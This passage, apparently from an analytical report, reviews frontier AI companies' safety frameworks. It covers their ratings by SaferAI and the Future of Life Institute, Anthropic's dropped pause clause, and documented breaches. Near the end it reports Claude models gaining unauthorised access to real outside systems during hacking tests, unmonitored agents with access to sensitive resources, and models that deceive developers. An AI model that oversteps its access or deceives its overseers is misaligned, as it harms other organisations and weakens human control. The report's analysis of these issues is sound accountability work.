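Some frameworks avoid the problem by fixing the baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023, though it states no baseline for its novice threshold. Amazon instead looks for help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Its example of a tool is internet search, but a rival's public chatbot also seems to qualify.

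Meta uses both kinds of baseline. Its framework covers a risk only if people could not bring about the outcome today without general-purpose AI, so rivals' chatbots are excluded from the comparison. But its glossary defines an uplift study, which tests how much a model helps people with a task, as a comparison with a control group that may use "existing AI models". Meta could therefore recognise a risk by comparing with what people can do without general-purpose AI, then find that its own model adds little to that risk compared with existing models.

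A reasonable argument for the moving baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download a rival's model that gives the same help. The argument is much weaker when the rival's model is available only through its developer's website, since the developer can still improve its filters or withdraw the model.

Anthropic has gone further and made some of its promises to delay depend on competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless.

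Anthropic argues that a developer that stopped alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its own ability to do safety research. This depends heavily on how far behind its competitors are and whether they would develop AI as fast without competition from Anthropic. A company that wants to keep going isn't a neutral judge of either question. As a check, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must publish its analysis of the competition and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Even so, the approach is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for what rivals do, although each signatory sets its own threshold for intolerable risk.

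### Do the reasons for brevity hold up?

Companies have some good reasons to write short frameworks or leave themselves discretion, the most common being that the science is young. Meta calls evaluating AI models a nascent science and keeps no fixed set of tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that weak frameworks may be natural in a field with so little experience.

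Scientific uncertainty explains why even the detailed frameworks have vague thresholds. It explains much less of the difference between detailed and thin frameworks, because every developer works with the same science, though the largest have more staff doing it. A company also doesn't need new science to name a decision-maker or promise a report. Stelling and colleagues compared the typical framework with the best existing practice and found the largest gap in governance and the smallest in risk analysis. We would expect roughly the opposite if scientific uncertainty were the main obstacle.

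Fixed rules can also stop working well over time, as Anthropic has found. Under its original three-month testing schedule, teams ran frequent tests when they could have been improving their methods, so it moved to a longer interval. It also came to see lists of required controls for future models as "overly rigid", and it revised its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026 because the idea proved hard to define. These are good reasons to expect revisions. But Anthropic's policy is still long. Where it removed controls, it added duties to report and explain, and it handles legal requirements in separate documents. Outsiders could have criticised a list of controls in advance, but they can assess Anthropic's argument for safety only once it has made one.

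A framework that leaves rules out can also become outdated. xAI's August 2025 framework relied on the company's basic refusal policy to prevent cyberattacks, because its models had performed below the level of a human professional in outside tests of realistic hacking tasks. That reasoning holds only while the models remain below that level. xAI promised to reassess the risk for future releases but set no level of ability that would require stronger safeguards.

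The defence most relevant to Cohere is that a developer selling to businesses may pose less risk. In its announcement, Cohere (2025) explained its approach as part of a focus on "real-world risks" and the needs of enterprise customers. The same reasoning would justify omitting autonomy risks, such as a model that replicates itself or takes over AI research. In early 2025, these could have seemed remote to a company whose customers were worried about data leaks and insecure code. G42 also omits autonomy risks, covering only biological and cyber threats, and Meta didn't add loss of control until April 2026.

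A business customer is probably less likely than an anonymous member of the public to want a biological weapon, and the seller knows who the customer is. But enterprise sales also make misuse harder to detect. According to its framework, Cohere offers private deployments on customers' own machines, where it has no access to their data or computing environment (Cohere, 2025). This protects privacy, but Cohere cannot monitor these deployments for dangerous use, so it depends heavily on choosing its customers well and building in safeguards beforehand.

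A company whose models pose less risk can justify lighter safeguards today and still state what would make it tighten them. Magic did this with its programming score. G42 presumes a model is below a threshold if it performs worse on relevant tests than another company's model that evaluators found to be safely below that threshold. Otherwise, G42 investigates further. Naver aims to test for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Writing rules like these would not take a large safety team, and METR's *Published company policies* now offers a sample framework for developers that have not reached the frontier.

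NVIDIA's framework is harder to defend on any of these grounds. NVIDIA is a large company, and it already counts biological weapons among the risks. It may see itself mainly as a chipmaker whose models are not at the frontier, but it could still have stated how capable a model would have to become before stricter rules applied, as Magic did with far fewer resources.

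## How did outside raters score the frameworks, and do they agree?

Two organisations regularly score frontier safety frameworks. SaferAI gives a percentage to each of the twelve published frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute gives letter grades to nine leading developers, four of which have no framework. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and both find large gaps in every framework. However, the institute took its criteria from SaferAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between raters with independent criteria.

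### How SaferAI turns a text into a percentage

Stelling and colleagues start from a standard for good risk management that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. They divide it into 65 criteria along four dimensions:

- Risk identification: whether the company classifies known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has gone past that limit.
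- Risk treatment: which safeguards the company will use, and how it will check that they keep working.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells the public.

The raters score each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. They give 0% if the company never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one.

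One criterion is whether the company has stated the greatest risk it will accept. It could set a number of deaths from biological weapons and an amount of financial losses from cyberattacks, or describe a scenario it would not tolerate. A promise to avoid "severe" harm earns little credit because nobody could measure whether the company had kept it. Every company scored below 25% on setting such limits.

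The raters score "we may consider" lower than "we will". They weight the criteria by importance to get a score for each of the four dimensions, then average those scores equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identification, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance, which gives it an overall score of 34%.

SaferAI now takes each framework at face value and ignores everything else a company has published. For its first ratings, in 2024, it also read research papers and system cards, the reports that developers publish about individual models. Stelling and colleagues explain that reading these gave large companies an advantage, because they publish more, and that a research paper may describe something a company tried once and then dropped. The first ratings graded companies out of 5 and considered anything above 4 strong, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*.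 SaferAI had switched to the 65 criteria and percentages by the time Semafor published *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions and another for governance. Two more then checked that they had scored all companies consistently. Rating twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 scores, and SaferAI published its reasoning for each, with quotations and a suggested improvement.

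### The twelve scores

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
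| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

These scores are already somewhat dated. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy before Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its current scores may differ from those in the table.

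SaferAI's scores are low, but it measured the frameworks against a standard it calls aspirational, drawn from industries that have had decades to learn from their accidents. Anthropic's 34% means its framework is far from what a regulator might expect of a nuclear plant, not that two thirds of it is wrong.

On some criteria, nearly every company scored close to zero. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audit. The median was also 0% for having an executive whose main job is to manage risk, a role that only Anthropic comes close to describing. Large companies in other industries ordinarily have audits and risk officers, so the novelty of AI does little to excuse the low scores on those two criteria.

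An average can also hide a serious weakness. xAI scored 22% for identifying risks, level with Google DeepMind, but only 5% for treating them, the lowest score of all. Its overall score partly offsets how little it promises to do about risks with how well it identifies them. That seems too generous, since identifying a danger protects nobody unless the company then acts. If SaferAI gave each company the score of its weakest dimension, OpenAI would lead with 28%, Anthropic would have 21%, and xAI would share last place with Cohere at 5%.

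### What the 51% ceiling means

SaferAI calculated the peer ceiling by taking the highest score any company received on each of the 65 criteria and applying the usual weights. This is the score an imaginary framework would get if it combined the best text companies have already written on each criterion. It comes to 51%, almost three times the median.

This helps answer the claim that stronger commitments are impractical. If Anthropic can name a risk officer, Microsoft and Amazon can't easily argue that no company could. The argument is weaker for the smallest developers, which might have the resources for any one of these practices but not for all of them.

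The ceiling, which takes the best of twelve scores on each criterion, is also probably a little too high. The raters had to choose between coarse grades, and the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp, so taking the best score tends to select cases where the raters were generous.

Copying the best published text on risk analysis would raise a company's score to at most 28%, which OpenAI has already reached and which is far short of SaferAI's standard. To score higher, companies would have to develop new limits on acceptable risk and new measurements that show whether a model and its safeguards stay within them. Copying would help much more in governance, where it could raise a score to 75% and the median is 20%.

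### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute relies on a panel of experts rather than a detailed marking scheme. For its summer 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. They sent the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade.

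For frameworks alone, the grades have changed noticeably since the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025):

| Company | Published framework in 2026 | Grade, July 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | D+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No | F | D- |
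| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not graded | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F |

The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed and credited it for its outside reviews. They criticized each of the others. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker and no audit. Meta gives its board no power over releases, and xAI names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold.

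Grades for four of these five companies went up over the year, but that doesn't necessarily mean their commitments became stronger. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade rose by two steps. The other reviewers may have cared more about the framework's detail and outside reviews. We can't tell, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets reviewers set their own weights. It also added a reviewer for the 2026 edition.

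Z.ai and Alibaba received grades above F even though they had no framework to assess. The institute says the panel gave both companies a little credit for signing general safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. It says reviewers also gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams.

The safety teams probably explain why Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- rather than an F. Signing commitments doesn't seem to explain it, because DeepSeek signed the same Chinese commitments and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but both got an F. Z.ai itself got an F in July 2025, more than a year after it signed in Seoul. The institute also attributes the two D- grades largely to Chinese regulation. This isn't very convincing, because DeepSeek operates under the same regulation, and the institute's own summary of Chinese rules for this domain lists no binding measure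 that applies directly to the three companies.

The D- grades for Z.ai and Alibaba therefore reflect a little credit for something other than a framework, since neither company has published one. xAI, which has, is only one step higher. For measuring how much companies have committed to in writing, Z.ai and Alibaba are best treated as having no score.

### Older ratings and an unused rubric

AI Lab Watch, a one-person project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scores what companies do about catastrophic risk, and their frameworks are only part of the score. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, so it doesn't cover Meta's rewritten framework or any other change made in 2026.

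The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker is older still, with its latest grades on record dating from February 2025. Unlike the other ratings, these grades measure whether each company kept the Seoul pledge, which a company could do with a mediocre framework. The Future of Life Institute's index now also includes adherence to the Seoul commitments, as one of ten indicators under information sharing.

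Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a rubric for grading frameworks before SaferAI's percentages or the tracker existed. Evaluators would grade a framework from A to F on each of seven broad criteria, such as robustness. They did not apply the rubric to any company themselves.

Stelling and colleagues built on this work but thought that criteria as broad as robustness don't specify what a company would have to do to satisfy them. They used 65 criteria based on specific practices instead, and they expect that a framework that scores high on these would also do well on the rubric. They didn't test this, and there is some reason to doubt it. A rater can tick off a capability threshold without asking whether it is set at the right level, but can hardly grade robustness without asking whether the framework would still work if the company had misjudged the danger. However, two raters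 would probably disagree more often about robustness than about whether a framework includes a specific practice.

### How far the raters agree

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rated five companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta.

The raters' agreement is less reassuring because they didn't work independently. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's four dimensions as its four indicators for frameworks, and SaferAI also supplied evidence for the reviewers' grading sheets. The reviewers chose the grades themselves, but if SaferAI's standard leaves out something important, they are likely to miss it too. The institute's overall grades aren't fully independent either, since it took much of its evidence on companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch.

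METR's December 2025 count of common elements is a better check. The six companies with all nine elements are also SaferAI's top six, if we ignore Amazon's tie with Microsoft. Cohere is last on both lists. METR didn't use SaferAI's criteria, so the best and worst frameworks seem recognisable without them.

The two lists differ more in the lower half. Magic has seven of METR's elements and NVIDIA has five, but SaferAI scored NVIDIA higher, at 16% to Magic's 11%. The main reason is governance, where NVIDIA scored 23% and Magic 10%. However, Magic's rule for stopping development is much easier to check than anything in NVIDIA's framework, so a reader who mainly wants promises that outsiders can verify might well prefer Magic's.

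SaferAI's scores support a rough grouping better than an exact ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI are nine points ahead of everyone else. Magic, Naver and Cohere are at the bottom, and the remaining seven companies are within eight points of each other. If we leave out governance and average the other three dimensions, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic and the order in the middle changes considerably, but the top two and the bottom three remain the same companies.

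### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind in one rating and trails it in another

SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. The raters were mostly measuring different things, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

SaferAI considered only the frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta explained in more detail than Google DeepMind how its models might cause a catastrophe. Meta scored 41% for this kind of risk modelling, the highest of any company, because it published specific threat scenarios. It also made more detailed promises to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind lost points for relying more heavily on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

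Even so, Meta's lead is too small to mean much. Meta is six points ahead of Google DeepMind in risk analysis, four in governance and one in identification, but seven points behind in treatment. If the raters had given Google DeepMind five more points in any one dimension, it would have ranked ahead of Meta.

Raters who include other evidence, such as safety research and reports on individual models, find a much larger difference. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Google DeepMind scores 2.01 overall out of 4.3, and Meta scores 1.32. But their grades for safety frameworks are only one grade step apart, and in July 2025 they were the same. Google DeepMind's overall lead comes mainly from testing its models, sharing information and avoiding harm from its current products.

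The two companies score similarly whenever raters assess the frameworks alone. The large gap appears only when raters also count what the companies do outside their frameworks. This suggests that a company's framework is not a very good guide to the rest of its safety work, although two companies are too few to establish that.

The remaining one-step difference may partly reflect a judgement about quality. The institute's reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling, as SaferAI did, but at least one considered the framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. SaferAI mainly records whether a company has described a process, so it could easily give a good score to a framework that this reviewer would mark down. The institute's reviewers also read Meta's April 2026 version, whose commitments differed slightly from those SaferAI scored.

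### SaferAI's link to G42

The most surprising result in SaferAI's table is that G42 ranked third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. G42 is an Emirati company with a much lower profile than those three. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

The raters may have been biased towards a text their own organisation had worked on. But they could also have scored it fairly and still rated it highly, because SaferAI presumably advised G42 to include what SaferAI considers important. In that case the score is accurate, but it mostly shows that G42 took the advice.

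METR found all nine common elements in G42's framework, which is some evidence that the text is fairly complete. However, G42 ranks third because of its governance score of 38%, which is second only to Anthropic's. On the average of the other three dimensions, it drops to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade G42, so there is no second score to compare. The safest conclusion is that G42 has one of the better frameworks in the middle group, but its exact rank is uncertain.

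### What the scores cannot show

None of these ratings measures whether a company does what its framework describes, so a careful company with a short framework will score worse than a careless company with a well-written one. SaferAI responds that its criteria cover only practices that a company ought to make public. Some companies may hesitate to publish detailed commitments that could expose them to lawsuits, but Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

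This answer is useful for finding out which companies have made promises that outsiders can hold them to, but less helpful for judging which company is safest. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's broader index also look at tests, incidents and research. However, much of that evidence also comes from the companies, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It cannot judge how well they protect model weights at all, because they rarely disclose this.

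The overall grade also includes indicators that have little to do with safe practice. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Someone could run a careful company and disagree with that statement. Both indicators belong to the information sharing domain, so they don't affect the framework grades, which is another reason to use those grades instead of the overall ones.

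SaferAI's method also does little to assess whether a promised safeguard would be effective. A company could set a threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it and still get credit for having one. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knows little about AI. Similarly, a rater looking for measurable commitments should welcome Meta's 80% target for refusing or safely answering dangerous biology requests, however lenient it is.

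Finally, the scores depend on judgement. Cohere explained that its framework leaves out the risk of self-replicating models because it considers the research too immature, with few clear theories of how harm would occur. SaferAI still gave it no more than 10% for justifying its omissions. That score is defensible if the reason is poor, but another rater might have been more generous, since most companies give no reason at all. SaferAI's raters discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so we can't tell from the published scores how often two raters working separately would have agreed.

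### How companies have responded

Companies have said little in public about their scores. When the institute published its previous index in December 2025, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently automatically. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately respond.

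Mistral has made the only substantial objection. After it came last in the summer 2026 index, it told the news agency AFP that the institute's method didn't suit the way it develops models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral releases its models' weights, so the businesses that use them can decide how to adapt them and which safeguards to add. In a statement to Axios, reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argued that the index penalises this approach, and that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

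Mistral has a point about some of the criteria. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot monitor every user or withdraw the model later, so it would probably lose points for risk treatment however careful it was. But this doesn't explain an F for having no framework. Meta's framework covers both open and closed releases, so developers can evidently write one that applies to open models. Researchers can examine an open model, but only after Mistral has decided to release it.

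The raters hope that publicity will push companies to improve. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, though he has an interest in saying so. He noted that more than half of the nine companies had taken part. SaferAI also sees a danger that companies may write stronger commitments mainly to improve their reputations.

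There is better evidence on how companies respond when outsiders test their frontier models and find problems. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors (Belfer Center, November 2026), identified 179 such findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. In 154 of these cases (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the problem without saying so. Still, a flaw in a model is more concrete and usually more urgent than a low score for a policy document, so we should not expect a poor rating alone to change much.

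## Have companies kept their commitments?

A company can let down the people who relied on its framework by breaking a promise or by weakening it. A developer that promises to test its models every three months but tests after four has broken its promise. If it first extends the interval to six months, it has weakened the promise, and testing after four months no longer breaks it.

Companies have rewritten their commitments more often than they have broken them outright, at least in the cases that outsiders know about. The three early adopters, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have all made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Most documented breaches are smaller failures, such as late tests, late safety reports and filters that were not running.

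### Anthropic's pause clause

When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it said its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic's log of revisions shows that the company gave up this commitment after almost two and a half years.

| Version | In effect from | Duty to pause | Other changes |
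|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards are not ready | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Still in force | Longer interval between tests, more room for judgement, new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Still in force | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Still in force | Narrower security standard |
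| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Gives way to promises that depend on competitors | Regular Risk Reports, public safety goals, rules for outside review |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reminder that Anthropic remains free to pause | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | – | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | – | New wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |

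In version 2.0, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it gave itself more discretion over when the promise applied. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Early signs that a model could replicate itself would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only further tests. But Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

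The May 2025 revision was much shorter but arguably more troubling. Anthropic amended a footnote to its level 3 security standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Outsiders can't put much trust in a rule that a company narrows just before applying it, though the narrower standard may well have been the realistic one, since a skilled engineer with legitimate access is far harder to stop than an outside hacker.

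Version 3.0 ended what Anthropic acknowledged had been a commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic instead described the safeguards it thought the whole industry needed, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its main argument was that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would carry on. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

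In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an AI newsletter post, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some of them now considered every AI company's safety promises worthless.

On a narrow reading, Anthropic did not break its commitments. The policy always allowed the board to amend it, the company published the new text, and there is no public evidence that the old text required a pause at the time. An exception for reckless rivals was not a new idea either. METR's 2023 outline had allowed for one, and version 2.0 included a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

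The critics have the stronger argument about the promise's value, though. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would harm the company, most obviously by causing it to lose ground to competitors. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. If the prospect of competition is a good enough reason to withdraw the promise before it has ever applied, outsiders should not have taken much reassurance from it.

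On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its rules, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule the threshold out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. The requirement was therefore close to applying when Anthropic replaced the rules. The timing alone doesn't show that the company wanted to avoid the requirement, because it was already publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting for the threshold to be crossed.

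Some parts of the policy became stronger. Risk Reports must cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk, since a company can run a dangerous model for months without selling it. Outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for an outside review, although it had not done so as of the August 2026 Risk Report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

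Anthropic also now keeps a public list of safety goals, which it promises to grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By April 2026, it reported that it had reached two of them: launching several ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These are modest achievements, since the first required Anthropic only to start the projects, not to succeed at them.

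The dispute was still going in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the rewrite in a list of criticisms of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility in a long reply, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier, and listed steps that had cost it money, including aggressive filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic doesn't care about safety, but a weaker one to people who want to rely on its written promises, because they must trust the company's judgement if it keeps the freedom to decide each case.

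### How the other developers revised their frameworks

OpenAI made its requirements partly dependent on competitors' behaviour ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In April 2025 it replaced its fixed ceiling on the risk of a released model with a judgement about whether the model's safeguards were sufficient. It also said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, reasoning that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own precautions could achieve. To make such an adjustment, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

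Anthropic's later change goes further than OpenAI's exception. OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors are also careful.

OpenAI's revision also removed persuasion from the list of risks that its framework tracks, saying other policies could handle it better. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. He pointed out that OpenAI no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models unless it planned to release the weights, and that its list of changes had not mentioned this. But OpenAI also introduced a separate internal report on whether safeguards work, alongside its existing reports on what models can do.

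Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development" or add other protections. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones because, it said, some precautions do society little good unless the whole field takes them. This is plausible for the security of model weights, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may be able to steal a rival's, but much less so for a company's own tests, which are useful whether or not anyone else runs them.

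In the same version, Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each threshold and began to address models that deceive their developers. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation as a risk and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Like Anthropic, it covered more dangers over time but weakened its promise to act on them unilaterally.

Meta's 2026 revision, which added loss of control to the risks its framework covers, is the clearest example of expansion. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and announced a safety report for its Muse Spark model. "More rigorous" is Meta's own judgment, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also graded the new text higher than the old one.

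xAI moved in the other direction before its framework was even final. The version it adopted in August 2025 dropped thresholds that had appeared in the February draft. Since xAI had called the February text a draft, it was entitled to change it.

### What companies did under their own rules

The most detailed confession comes from the company with the most detailed policy. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it found four places where it had fallen short of the letter of the text:

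- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tests of autonomy that the policy specified, without first updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy described.

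Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, and the company believed it had led to better tests. The missing margin is more serious, because the margin was supposed to guarantee that no model could pass a danger threshold between two rounds of testing. Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests to six months, so the breach would not show up in later compliance checks.

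Other companies' best-known failures concern safety reports. Google publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, on 16 April. Google explained that the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them. The Seoul text does not require a report on the day of release, so whether Google violated it depends on how one interprets the promise of transparency. Still, a report published three weeks after a model's public release is of little help in deciding whether the release was wise.

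xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the launch in unusually blunt terms for rivals. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but at that point outsiders could not see the results. xAI had also broken a simpler promise. In its February draft it had planned to issue a revised framework within three months, and it missed that date by about as long again.

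In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with High cybersecurity ability, also alleging a breach of California law. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If OpenAI's reading is right, it kept its commitment, but the public had no way of knowing what the commitment meant until the company explained it after the release.

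The longest lapse on record came to light in August 2026. Anthropic has relied since May 2025 on classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Next Web considered this the most serious matter in Anthropic's August Risk Report, although most coverage led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

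Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, because the company can identify them. Anthropic's policy also lets trusted users bypass the filters, but that exemption was meant for people the company had chosen and could control. It seems very unlikely that it was meant to cover 133 million conversations. The gap also lasted through the February 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic promised to maintain or improve these protections.

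Mowshowitz lists several other awkward episodes from the same report, including unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and direct training on misaligned behaviour during the development of a production model. Anthropic disclosed all of this itself, which counts in its favour. The new requirement to publish Risk Reports, the main thing it offered in place of the pause, is evidently leading it to disclose some uncomfortable information.

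Not every safety failure breaches a framework. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Each time, the model was taking a hacking test and had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. No commitment in Anthropic's policy clearly forbids such an accident. But a framework depends on its tests, and a company that does not know whether its test environment is cut off from the internet has less control over testing than the framework implies.

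### What outsiders found when they got inside

Public documents aren't enough to judge whether a company's account of its own risk is fair. The best evidence comes from METR, which has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times with access to nonpublic material.

| Review | Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
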